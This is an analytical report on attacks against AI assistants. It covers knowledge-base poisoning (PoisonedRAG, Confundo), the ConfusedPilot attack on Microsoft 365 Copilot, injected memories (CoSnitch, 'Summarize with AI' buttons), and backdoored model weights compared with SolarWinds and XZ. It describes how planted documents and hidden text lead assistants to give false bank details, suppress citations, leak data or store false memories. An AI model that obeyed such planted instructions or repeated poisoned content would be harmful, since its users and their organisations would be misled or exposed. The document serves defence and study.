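Many of the early tests used short texts that the software could store whole. A company's documents are longer, and the software may split a planted paragraph between two passages. If it splits Tolland's entry, one passage might contain the name and the word "certificate" while the next contains the false date. If the two halves scored 0.73 and 0.66, neither would reach the top three in the earlier example, and the buyer would get the right answer.

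Buyers also choose their own words. Tolland may have prepared for a question about a "valid pressure certificate", but a buyer may ask whether Tolland is "still approved for the high-pressure line".

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both problems in *Confundo*. Their system split documents into 128-token passages and retrieved three at a time, because these settings gave the most accurate answers without an attack. The questions came from three sets, about the Harry Potter books, news articles and scanned documents. On the Harry Potter questions, with Llama 3 8B as the language model, the best of four existing attacks succeeded 54% of the time. Rephrasing the questions cut the existing attacks' success by a further 40–50%.

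Zou and colleagues had found rephrasing the question much less effective against PoisonedRAG, whose success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. They planted five texts per question, while Hu, Jiang and colleagues planted one. If rephrasing kept one or two of the five from being retrieved, several would still get through.

The Confundo attack trains a small language model to write planted texts. During training, the model gets a higher reward if its text scores well with three different retrievers and leads a stand-in model to the false answer. The text must also work for several versions of the question and read naturally. Because a knowledge base may split documents into pieces, Confundo cuts the text at a random point during training and bases the reward on the more effective half. The model therefore learns to write text in which either half may be enough on its own.

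Confundo succeeded 88% of the time on the Harry Potter questions with a single text of about 31 words, and rephrasing reduced this rate by only 7%. Without training to handle splitting and rephrasing, the rate was about 60%. When Hu, Jiang and colleagues tried several other language models in the target system, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate stayed between 86% and 92%.

This experiment's result is more worrying than PoisonedRAG's because the attacker needs no knowledge of the target system. But the attacker still has to choose the question in advance and train a model to write the text. A supplier with a lapsed certificate is unlikely to do this, though someone else could do the work once and sell the result. A text generator trained with Confundo on one set of news questions still succeeded 74% of the time on news questions outside that set.

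Confundo can also hide its text from people. The researchers built a homepage for an invented academic and added text to its code that browsers were set not to display. A retrieval system that copied the page answered 40 questions about the academic correctly before the text was added and only two afterwards. The researchers present this as a way for site owners to protect their pages from copying, but it would work equally well on a supplier's page. A Brackwater clerk who opened the page in a browser to check it would see nothing wrong.

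In some systems, the attacker may also not need to know the question. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes planted rules that rank highly for every type of question an operator might ask. However, it counts an attack as successful when a planted rule reaches the model, so its results apply only to the retrieval condition.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

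All these experiments used systems that the researchers built themselves. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), by contrast, attacked a commercial product in *ConfusedPilot*: Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers questions from a company's own files. Their attacker is an employee who can save a document to a shared drive and let colleagues read it. The employee has no special privileges and cannot open or change the documents that contain the correct information.

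In one example, a saleswoman named Eve writes a false report that jacket sales have collapsed. At first this fails, because when a director asks about sales, Copilot gives both Eve's figures and the genuine ones, with a link to each report. The director would presumably then question Eve.

Eve then adds a sentence claiming that her report takes precedence over all others, and Copilot gives only her figures. When she adds another asking Copilot not to cite the report for privacy reasons, it also leaves out the link. When she adds a third marking the report as confidential, Copilot refuses to answer the question, even though the genuine report is still available. These additions are instructions as well as false data, which raises the question of whether ConfusedPilot is really prompt injection.

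RoyChowdhury and colleagues stored between 100 and 500 genuine documents on a topic, added malicious ones, and kept asking Copilot the same question until its answer changed. The change took between 74 seconds and about 12 minutes, depending on the attack and the number of documents. It wasn't immediate because Copilot searches an index that it updates periodically.

The same delay allowed false information to briefly outlast its source. After Eve deleted her report, Copilot continued to use it for about 42 seconds on average and gave a link that no longer worked. If she removed the false text but kept the document, the effect lasted about 74 seconds.

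A false answer can last much longer if somebody copies it. Suppose a Brackwater buyer pastes the assistant's answer about Tolland into a supplier review and saves it in a shared folder. Even if a clerk corrects Tolland's page the next day, the assistant can still retrieve the false claim from the review. The claim may even look more reliable there, since the review's author is a Brackwater employee with no reason to lie. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this spread and point out that the attacker could delete the original to avoid discovery.

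Microsoft has changed Copilot since 2024. In its account of Copilot's security, Microsoft says that classifiers detect and block injected instructions at several layers, and that once Copilot has detected an attack, it ignores compromised instructions in the documents it retrieves. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that companies can now stop Copilot from using external email in its answers, and that one edition of Microsoft's email security service now includes protection against prompt injection.

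These measures should make Eve's added instructions work less often, although an instruction that the classifiers miss could still work. They do much less against a report that is false but contains no instructions. In 2024 Copilot handled that case fairly well by presenting both reports, but only because the genuine report existed and the search found it.

SPARK Lab, the University of Texas group behind the research, says the problem also appeared outside Microsoft, in retrieval systems using Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models. The group puts most of the blame on companies that set up access to their data badly.

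### How this differs from poisoned training data

A planted document doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect doesn't depend on the model's training. Copilot's answers changed within minutes of a document's arrival, whereas the contractor who cleans Brackwater's tickets would have to wait for the next round of fine-tuning. The contractor might also need dozens of false tickets to create a backdoor, while one well-written document can change an answer.

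The effect is also narrower, since Tolland's false entry matters only when a question brings it into the top three search results. The question works somewhat like a backdoor's trigger, but the buyer supplies it during ordinary work and the attacker only has to predict it.

This makes a planted document easier to trace than a backdoor. Brackwater could record which passages the model received for each answer and check those behind a bad order. No comparable record connects an answer to a particular training example. But testing the model alone would not reveal the planted document, because the model is sound. Replacing the model might not help either, since Confundo worked about equally well with every language model tested.

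### Who can write to the store

All of these attacks start with someone who can add text to the store. Korn mentions doing this by editing a wiki page, uploading a file to a shared folder or compromising a source from which the company takes data. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a document and do not address how many real systems would allow it. Often, a great many people can add documents to a company's internal store.

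Companies mostly set these permissions before they had an assistant. Shared drives are useful because staff can add files without asking, and most wrong documents did little harm because few people opened them. Those who did could see whose folder the document was in and how old it was. Retrieval makes every indexed passage a possible source for any colleague's answer, so anyone who can save a file to an indexed drive can now influence what the assistant tells other people.

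Ordinary access controls don't prevent this, because they protect each document separately. Eve could not edit the genuine sales report, but she only needed to save a report of her own that ranked highly for the same question. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a person without authority gets a trusted program to act on their behalf. They also argue that the suppliers of such systems have focused more on threats from outsiders than from employees.

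Mistakes in granting access widen the group further. RoyChowdhury and colleagues consider such mistakes very common in companies with thousands of employees. Microsoft includes SharePoint management tools with Copilot to address oversharing, a related problem in which people can read files they shouldn't. The tools may help a company find folders that are open to everyone, but many people have write access because their jobs require it.

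At Brackwater, about 400 suppliers and the purchasing staff can already write to the store. An assistant that saved its own summaries there would add another source of text, which might repeat other people's errors.

Brackwater could give one clerk sole permission to change certificate dates. That would stop Tolland from entering a false date directly, at least if the clerk checked each certificate with its issuer. But the clerk would have to process changes from 400 suppliers, and a backlog would leave the assistant with more outdated records. Brackwater may therefore want to restrict only the facts on which a false answer would be expensive, such as certificates and bank details, and let suppliers keep updating their own telephone numbers.

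## Is poisoning different from prompt injection?

Eve's false sales report did little harm until she added a sentence telling Copilot to prefer it to every other report. The document then contained both false data and an instruction she had no authority to give. To stop similar attacks, a company has to know whether it is defending against false data, unauthorized instructions, or a single problem that includes both.

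### The case for a difference

Prompt injection gives the model an instruction while it is being used. Poisoning changes what the model has learned or treats as true, so it does its usual task with bad information. Suppose a Brackwater buyer asks the assistant for Tolland Seals' bank account. If the assistant repeats a false number from Tolland's page, it has done what the buyer asked, but with poisoned data. If it obeys a line on the page telling it to forward the buyer's contact list, which the buyer never wanted, that is prompt injection.

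*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector built on this distinction. It compares a user's question with a retrieved passage and checks whether any instruction-like text in the passage conflicts with what the user wants. A plain falsehood creates no such conflict. In one example from the PoisonedRAG attack, the user asks how many episodes a television show's fourth season had, and the planted passage fluently gives the wrong number. The passage contains no instructions, and it would be just as false if the user had asked something else.

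The two problems also need different fixes. Even a perfect filter for instructions would let the false account number through, and Brackwater could verify every fact in its store without removing a command hidden on one of its pages.

### The case against

The usual argument for treating poisoning and prompt injection as one problem is that instructions and data share a channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language that programs use to query a database. If a website pastes a visitor's words straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, a fixed command with a blank for the visitor's words, which the database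 treats only as a value.

A language model has no such blank, because it predicts each token from the developer's rules, the buyer's question and the retrieved passages together. Developers can mark the passages as data or train the model to give the rules priority. David C describes these measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make one, and argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

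This explains why hidden commands work, but not why false facts do. If someone has stored the wrong bank account in a database, a parameterised query will still return it, and that is not SQL injection.

A better argument is that one sentence can be both a false statement and a command. Suppose Tolland's page falsely says that Brackwater's finance director has exempted Tolland from the usual second approval. Grammatically this is a claim, but an assistant that accepts it will skip the approval, just as it would if it obeyed an order to do so.

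The most effective prompt injections now resemble social engineering, in which a con artist gets people to act on a false story, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Early injections were often blunt orders on a web page, which newer models are less likely to follow. In 2025, outside researchers showed OpenAI an email that read like a routine follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. It claimed that the reader's assistant had full authority to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to an outside system. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI concludes that, for a filter, detecting such a message is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its advice to users includes a similar example, in which misinformation in an email tricks an agent into sharing bank statements.

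NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker controls, which is why Vassilev and colleagues classify PoisonedRAG as indirect prompt injection. This is a sensible way to work out who could carry out an attack, but it is less useful for choosing a defence. Most of the specific measures they list for indirect injection, such as filtering out instructions or telling the model to disregard them, would do nothing about a false account number. Their more general advice, to design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, applies to both injected instructions and false data.

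Researchers who study retrieval sometimes treat prompt injection as a kind of poisoning. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tests four ways of poisoning a document, including changing a name or number and adding an instruction to override the model's other instructions.

### One supplier page, altered twice

A dishonest bookkeeper at Tolland who maintains its page on Brackwater's portal might want to divert Brackwater's payments to a private account. The bookkeeper could replace the account number on the page, or could leave the correct number and add an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to put a different number on any order it drafts for Tolland. The table compares both methods with a false ticket that the contractor adds to Brackwater's fine-tuning data.

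| | False account number on the page | Hidden command on the page | False fine-tuning ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | A document the assistant retrieves | A document the assistant retrieves | Examples in the training set |
| When the effect begins | When the search index picks up the change | When the search index picks up the change | After the next training run |
| How long it lasts | Until someone corrects the page and the index updates | Until someone removes the line and the index updates | Until Brackwater retrains or replaces the model |
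| Whom it reaches | Buyers who need Tolland's bank details | Buyers whose questions bring up the page | Potentially everyone who uses the model |
| Would a filter for instructions notice? | No | Often, if the command is blunt | Probably not, if the ticket looks ordinary |

The two altered pages are much more like each other than like the ticket. They need the same access, take effect at the same time and last equally long. They differ somewhat in reach, because the false number matters only when someone needs Tolland's bank details, whereas a command could tell the assistant to do something unrelated, such as forwarding a file. How much harm the command could do depends on what Brackwater lets the assistant do.

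Pages with injected instructions and pages with false claims differ most in how well a filter detects them. The detector in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* flagged only 0.7% of PoisonedRAG's false passages. The underlying model had flagged 14.3% before its developers trained it to recognise injected instructions. The training probably made it better at spotting commands but less likely to flag text that was merely odd. This is one small detector that nobody had trained to check facts, so the result doesn't show that false passages are undetectable. But a company that buys a filter for injections should not assume that the filter also protects against false records.

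The filter might miss the hidden command too. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. If the bookkeeper rewrote the command as a notice that Tolland had moved its account, it would be hard to distinguish from notices honest suppliers send when they change banks.

Neither injected commands nor false passages are clearly more effective. In *RefineRAG*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) planted five texts for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions and tested two fairly old models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. Texts with injected commands produced the attacker's answer 80% and 75% of the time, compared with 54% and 61% for PoisonedRAG's false passages. RefineRAG's false passages, which were worded more carefully, succeeded 90% and 85% of the time. On the MS-MARCO questions, the commands and the RefineRAG passages tied.

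Those figures may favor the commands, because Wang and colleagues counted only answers that strictly matched the attacker's, and a command can dictate an answer's wording. Newer models may also be less likely to obey such commands. Wang and colleagues point out that an injection, like any other planted text, fails if it is never retrieved.

An attacker can use both poisoning and prompt injection. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes how researchers at the security company Zenity did so against Microsoft 365 Copilot. They found that Copilot indexed every email in a user's inbox, including unopened ones. They sent an email that contained false bank details for a supplier, worded to match a question about that supplier's account. Hidden text in the email instructed Copilot to ignore other sources and controlled its citations. When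 the user asked for the supplier's bank details, Copilot gave the false ones and cited a legitimate-looking file.

MITRE ATLAS records this attack as both RAG poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Both labels fit because the email contained false details, which supplied the answer, and commands, which suppressed the genuine records that might have contradicted it. If Brackwater had only one record of Tolland's account, the bookkeeper would not need a command because there would be no competing record to suppress.

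### Memory poisoning

David Kasabji distinguishes an injection, which typically ends with the conversation, from a false memory, which lasts. This distinction works less well once an injection can write to memory. As MITRE points out, users add memories by asking, so an attacker who can inject a prompt can make the same request.

MITRE ATLAS records a case in which a researcher hid a prompt in the header of a Google Doc, in tiny type that matched the background. When a user with access to the document referred to it in a conversation with ChatGPT, the prompt made ChatGPT save a list of false facts and use them in later conversations. Deleting the document afterward would not have removed the false facts ChatGPT had saved, but it would have kept the prompt from doing the same to other people with access to the document.

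An assistant can save injected instructions to memory as well as false facts, so an injection can evidently outlive its conversation. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, an account of a talk by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a document that made Microsoft 365 Copilot remember that its user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and preferred replies in Mandarin Chinese. The first two are false facts, but the language preference works as a standing instruction, and Copilot followed it when the user later asked questions in English. Rehberger also hid a prompt in what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein. The resulting memory made Copilot send to Rehberger's server any password the user pasted into a later conversation.

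The same route let an attacker delete genuine memories, which changes an assistant's answers without adding anything false. Copilot displayed "Memory updated" in small type when it saved something. But changes to memory left no entries in the company's audit log, according to Microsoft documentation from April 2026 cited by Embrace The Red. Microsoft reported in December 2025 that it had fixed the flaws that let documents add and delete memories.

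### Advertisements in an assistant's memory

Businesses have used this technique to promote themselves. The attempts cited by Search Engine Journal come from a February 2026 Microsoft study, in which researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One company sold security products. The prompts were hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and typically instructed a visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive ones included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store.

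Setting up such a button takes little skill. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that generate the links, and the tools' makers promote them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A foundry that wanted Brackwater's business could add a button to its blog in an afternoon.

Microsoft classes the text in the link as prompt injection and what the assistant stores as memory poisoning, using two headings from MITRE's catalogue. These are successive stages, and a defender has different opportunities at each. Marking retrieved documents as untrusted would not help at the first stage, because the text arrives in the box where the buyer normally types. But the link is conspicuous, and Microsoft recommends searching emails and chat messages for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Once saved, the note looks much like a preference that the buyer chose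 to store, and a filter for instructions may find nothing.

A saved note reaches fewer people than an altered supplier page, because it normally affects only the user whose assistant stored it. To influence all of Brackwater's buyers, the foundry would have to get each of them to click. But the note can affect answers to questions unrelated to the original page.

The success rate of these attempts is unknown. Microsoft's researchers say the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time as developers added protections. In several cases, they could no longer reproduce behaviour in Copilot that others had reported. They do not say how many people clicked a button, how many assistants saved the note, or whether anyone bought anything as a result.

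### CoSnitch

A flaw that Microsoft fixed in August 2026 shows the two stages in one product. *CoSnitch* (2026), by Varonis, the data security company that reported the flaw, describes three weaknesses in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of the assistant. One let a link run an attacker's prompt as soon as the page loaded, without the user pressing Enter. Another let the prompt collect data from connected services such as Gmail and send it to an outside server.

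The remaining weakness involved Copilot's memory. The researchers published a web page with hidden text and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot fetched the whole page, followed the hidden instruction to save a memory, and returned a normal-looking summary. In one demonstration, Copilot saved a memory that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. A user who later asked about that vulnerability could have been falsely reassured, even though the new conversation contained no malicious text.

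According to Varonis, the memory remained until the user found and deleted it, even after the user's password was changed, all active sessions were ended and the device was re-enrolled. These are standard steps after an account break-in, meant to shut out an intruder, but this attacker never needed to return.

Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, published on the day of the fix, classes the flaw as command injection and does not mention memory. It lists the impact as information disclosure, rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10, and credits a Varonis researcher and two other people. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the flaw and that users do not need to do anything. Microsoft and Varonis both say they know of no attacks that exploited it.

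Closing the route is most of the remedy for data theft, but it may not be enough for a false memory, because blocking new injections doesn't by itself delete a note left by an earlier one. The advisory doesn't state whether Microsoft looked for such notes. Attacks like this should be recorded under both headings, because a security team that read only the official classification would have little reason to check its users' memories.

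An assistant could also store a falsehood without an injection. If it chose for itself what to remember, it might save the false expiry date from Tolland's page because the date seemed useful. Rehberger suggests that the assistant should propose each memory and wait for approval, unless the user clearly asked for it. The buyer could then reject both a planted command and a planted fact, though a buyer with no reason to doubt the date would probably accept it.

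### Where the line holds and where it blurs

The distinction is strongest for training data, because the argument about a shared channel does not apply to it. The model does not carry out requests while Brackwater fine-tunes it. If a supplier's email contained a command to approve the supplier and the clerk ignored it, training would adjust the weights to make the clerk's reply more likely, so if anything the model would learn to ignore such commands.

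MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* entry places the vulnerability in the model itself. A prompt injection might deliver a backdoor's trigger, for instance in a document an agent reads, but blocking that document would leave the backdoor in the model's weights. Poisoning and prompt injection also differ in every row of the table except perhaps the last, so a defence against one should not count as a defence against the other.

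When an AI system retrieves documents, the difference between poisoning and prompt injection depends on how the attacker words the text. The difference still matters when Brackwater chooses a filter, but it is a poor basis for dividing responsibility between two teams, since the bookkeeper can replace a false statement with a command in a minute. The difference is even less clear when the system has memory, because an injected command can leave a false fact, another command or both there.

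An engineer could often find out where a wrong account number came from by asking the model the same question under different conditions. If removing Tolland's page from the model's input makes the number disappear, the page is the likely cause. If only clearing the buyer's saved memories makes it disappear, a memory probably caused it. If it persists with both removed, the weights are a likely source. The test would not show whether the page contained a lie or a command, so someone would still have to read it, including any text that a browser hides.

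Brackwater could limit the damage from both versions of the page without deciding whether to call them poisoning or prompt injection. David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and another programmer: while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person has. Tolland cannot alter Brackwater's orders, so an assistant that has just read Tolland's page should not be able to alter them either. That rule would limit the damage from the hidden command. To guard against the false account number, Brackwater would also need a rule that the assistant cannot rely on Tolland's page alone to establish where Brackwater sends Tolland's money.

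## Is poisoning different from supply-chain compromise?

Brackwater can check Tolland's bank details against a second source, but it has no similar check for the model behind its assistant, which it bought ready-made from a developer. Someone who corrupted that model before the sale would have reached Brackwater through a product it trusted. Attackers have reached software users this way for years, as the SolarWinds and XZ Utils cases show.

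### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. According to the US Government Accountability Office's summary, *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company in September 2019. The intruders first added test code to Orion. From February 2020 they hid malicious code in a file that later went out with Orion's updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received it, and the Russians spied on a smaller, more valuable group of them, including US government agencies.

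The hidden code was a backdoor in the older sense of the word, a program that gives an intruder remote access to a computer. FireEye, the security company that uncovered the campaign, described the backdoor in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The program lay dormant for up to two weeks, then contacted the attackers' server for commands to copy files, run programs or switch off security services. It disguised this traffic as Orion's own.

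XZ Utils is a free package for compressing files that many Linux systems include. In March 2024 a programmer, Andres Freund, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) attributes the delay to malicious code in the two newest versions of the package. Most of the code was in the project's public files, disguised as compressed test data, but the line that activated it was only in the release packages that Linux distributors download.

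Somebody with permission to change the project had added the code. Freund thought this person was probably involved, rather than the victim of a break-in, because they had also posted on several mailing lists about "fixes" for the errors the code caused. Few Linux distributions had adopted the new versions by then, and most of those only in pre-release software.

The SolarWinds attack began with an intrusion, but the XZ attack probably didn't. The XZ culprit seems to have been a trusted person who misused legitimate access, like the contractor who cleans Brackwater's tickets. A supply-chain compromise therefore doesn't always require an intrusion, so the lack of one is a poor reason to put poisoning in a separate category.

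### What carries over to AI

A company that uses AI often depends on models and data that others made. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it. Brackwater's developer may have started from someone else's model, and that model's makers may have used a dataset that others compiled from a public web archive. Brackwater relies on all of these parties but has a contract only with its developer.

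One change early in a supply chain can reach many companies. A false page in a popular dataset could affect every model trained on that dataset and every customer of those models, much as one altered file reached SolarWinds' customers.

However, an attacker has much less control over poisoned text than over compromised software. The SolarWinds intruders could choose which victims to exploit and shut the program down on the others. The XZ attacker fixed the backdoor's faults in the next release. Someone who plants text on the web usually cannot tell which models were trained on it, and cannot correct a mistake until developers collect new data and train again.

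Because a poisoned model works independently of the attacker, defenders also lose one means of stopping it. GAO reports that Microsoft and other companies made the SolarWinds code ineffective by redirecting traffic away from the domain it contacted. A model that has learned to recommend Tolland Seals does not need to contact the attacker, so there is no traffic to redirect. The agents that Hu, Hu and colleagues trained to download an attacker's script are an exception, since blocking the website would at least stop the download.

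### Malware, backdoored weights and poisoned data

Three kinds of attack tend to go by the name of a "poisoned model", although they have different causes and need different checks.

| | Malware packed with a model | Backdoored weights | Honest model trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changed | A program that runs when someone installs or loads the model | The model's weights | Text or examples that the developer collected |
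| Is the publisher deceived? | Usually not, because the publisher is the attacker | Usually not, for the same reason | Yes |
| What the victim suffers | The attacker's program runs on the victim's computer | The model misbehaves, perhaps only after a trigger | The model misbehaves, perhaps only after a trigger |
| Could a malware scanner find it? | Yes, if it recognises the program | No, because there is no malicious program | No, because there is no malicious program |

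Malware packed with a model recently appeared on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The security company HiddenLayer found it on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a file, such as loader.py.

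That file first ran decoy code that looked like an ordinary model loader. Then a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum fetched commands from the internet. On Windows, those commands installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack did not work on Mac or Linux computers.

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. The number of real victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

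In this attack, the attackers used the model only as bait. The malicious code was in a separate file and would have stolen the same passwords even if the model had been flawless. Attackers can also put code inside the model file itself if it uses pickle, a format that lets a file run commands when a program opens it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that a newer format, SafeTensors, protects against this but not against a model that behaves maliciously.

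Backdoored weights are a form of model poisoning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes them from malware because the model has learned a hidden rule and executes no malicious code. An attacker can teach the rule with poisoned examples or edit the weights directly. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Tanveer edited a small share of the weights in models that others had trained. Tanveer describes the result as a supply-chain risk that conventional provenance checks do not cover.

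Tanveer also built a scanner and tried it on 5 backdoored and 17 clean models. It labelled four of the backdoored models correctly and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a company that rejected every model with that label would have rejected all the clean ones.

In the last case, the publisher scrapes the web, unknowingly collects planted pages, and releases the resulting model in good faith. The model's weights may contain the same backdoor as those of a deliberately doctored model, so a customer who tested both might see no difference. Investigating the publisher could expose a fraud in the other two cases, but it would reveal nothing here.

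### Whether anyone can take the bad part out

After discovering the SolarWinds attack, FireEye named the file and the section of code that contained the backdoor. Other companies could then search for that file, and SolarWinds could remove the code and issue a clean version. Freund quoted the line that activated the XZ backdoor. The attackers had carefully hidden both backdoors, but programmers who knew where to look could read the code.

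A model's weights are harder to read, but it is sometimes possible. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer simple factual questions correctly even if the user suggested a wrong answer. The poisoned versions learned to agree with the user whenever the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar then compared each model's weights with the original model's and calculated how strongly the changes responded to each token in the vocabulary. Several clean fine-tuned models served as a baseline.

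In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token that stood out most was part of the trigger. An auditor who got "ledger" from this calculation could start testing phrases that contained it. But when Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method had found a trace of the backdoor but not the part that made it work. In the 32-layer model, no block of four neighbouring layers was essential to the backdoor, though the first eight layers together were.

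The method also needs a trusted copy of the original model, and an attacker who knows about the method can train the model to suppress the trace. When Khilar trained a model this way, the calculation no longer ranked the trigger first, and the backdoor worked every time. The tests also didn't include models much larger than a billion weights.

Backdoors from pretraining may be even harder to remove. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose makers had deliberately planted a harmless backdoor, in which a three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German. They identified the ten attention heads (small components that pass information between words) that mattered most to the switch, and compared them with the ten that mattered most when the model was writing French or German normally.

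They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

J = heads in both lists ÷ heads in either list

The overlap index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Chance alone would give an index below 0.01. An engineer who disabled the shared heads to remove the backdoor might therefore damage the model's ability to handle ordinary French or German.

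*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that in the 8-billion-weight model from the same family, the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of language. This differs somewhat from what Lasnier and colleagues concluded, but both accounts could be right, because the clearest overlap they found in that model was in late layers, and the signal might travel separately before then. If so, blocking it earlier might do less damage, but a defence that searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

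These studies involve a known backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task of finding an unknown one, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and a defender could not list every possible trigger of several words. The researchers conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

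Microsoft found that part of a trigger, or a misspelt version, often activates a model's backdoor, so defenders can find the backdoor without finding the exact phrase. Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but does not remove them. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, a company's main option after a positive result is to discard the model.

That may be less of a disadvantage for a customer than it sounds. Brackwater would replace a faulty Orion file with a clean version rather than repair it, and it could do the same with a model if the developer had a clean one. The developer has the harder job because it must find the poisoned data and train the model again, and a backdoor can survive later training on clean data.

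Removing malicious code does not always end a software attack. The SolarWinds intruders often deleted their own tools once they had obtained genuine logins. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the fake Privacy Filter on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it. Deleting a backdoored model stops the backdoor, but someone would still have to review the orders the model had drafted.

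### What a signature attests

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of its files and signs the hash with a secret key. The customer computes the hash again and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. If the check succeeds, the files came from the holder of the secret key and nobody has changed them since. *Sentry* (2025) applies the same procedure to datasets.

Google (2025) presents signing as a first step towards trusting a model, which it calls an "uninspectable collection of weights". Signing would have helped against the false Privacy Filter, because the attackers could not have produced OpenAI's signature. It would also reveal if someone altered an honest developer's model on its way to Brackwater. But in both cases the customer has to know whose signature to expect, because Open-OSS could have put a valid signature on its own repository.

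The signature must also cover everything that affects how the model runs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that depends on publishers signing only some files, such as the weights, but not the templates that prepare a user's text for the model. Signing and checking the whole package prevents the attack. A signature on the weights alone would not have covered loader.py either.

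A signature doesn't show what happened to a model before the publisher signed it. The guarantee in the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a program for signing models, covers only tampering "after training". If an honest developer signed a model that had learned from poisoned web pages, the signature would still be valid.

Signatures have the same limit in ordinary software. In the SolarWinds supply-chain compromise, the malicious Orion file carried the company's own signature because the attackers had inserted their code before the company signed it. The weakness of signatures therefore doesn't distinguish poisoning from supply-chain compromise, though people sometimes cite it as proof that the two are different.

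A more important difference is that checking a product against its source materials can expose a supply-chain compromise but would probably miss poisoning. In the XZ case, anyone could compare the release package with the project's public source and find the added line. The equivalent check for a model would be to retrain it from the same data, which is extremely expensive for a large model. If the data contained planted pages, the second model would probably learn from them too, so a perfect match would show only that the developer had described the training process honestly.

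### What an inventory attests

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published voluntary guidance on a version for AI. This guidance, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), recommends recording a hash for each model and dataset, the models each model was derived from, and where each dataset came from. It also recommends explaining how each dataset was collected, cleaned and labelled.

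Brackwater could accurately record in the entry for its tickets that they came from the purchasing helpdesk, that clerks wrote the answers, and that a contractor cleaned them. The entry would still be accurate if the contractor had added 50 false tickets before anyone computed the hash. Similarly, an entry for the pretraining data might correctly name a public web archive that contained planted comments.

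An inventory is more useful once someone has found a problem. A company with a good software inventory could have searched it for the two bad versions of XZ. If a researcher found poison in a public dataset, Brackwater could check a similar record to see whether that dataset was used to build its model, provided the developer had disclosed the dataset. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group cautions that an inventory is not enough on its own and has to be connected to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

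### The reply from the supply-chain side

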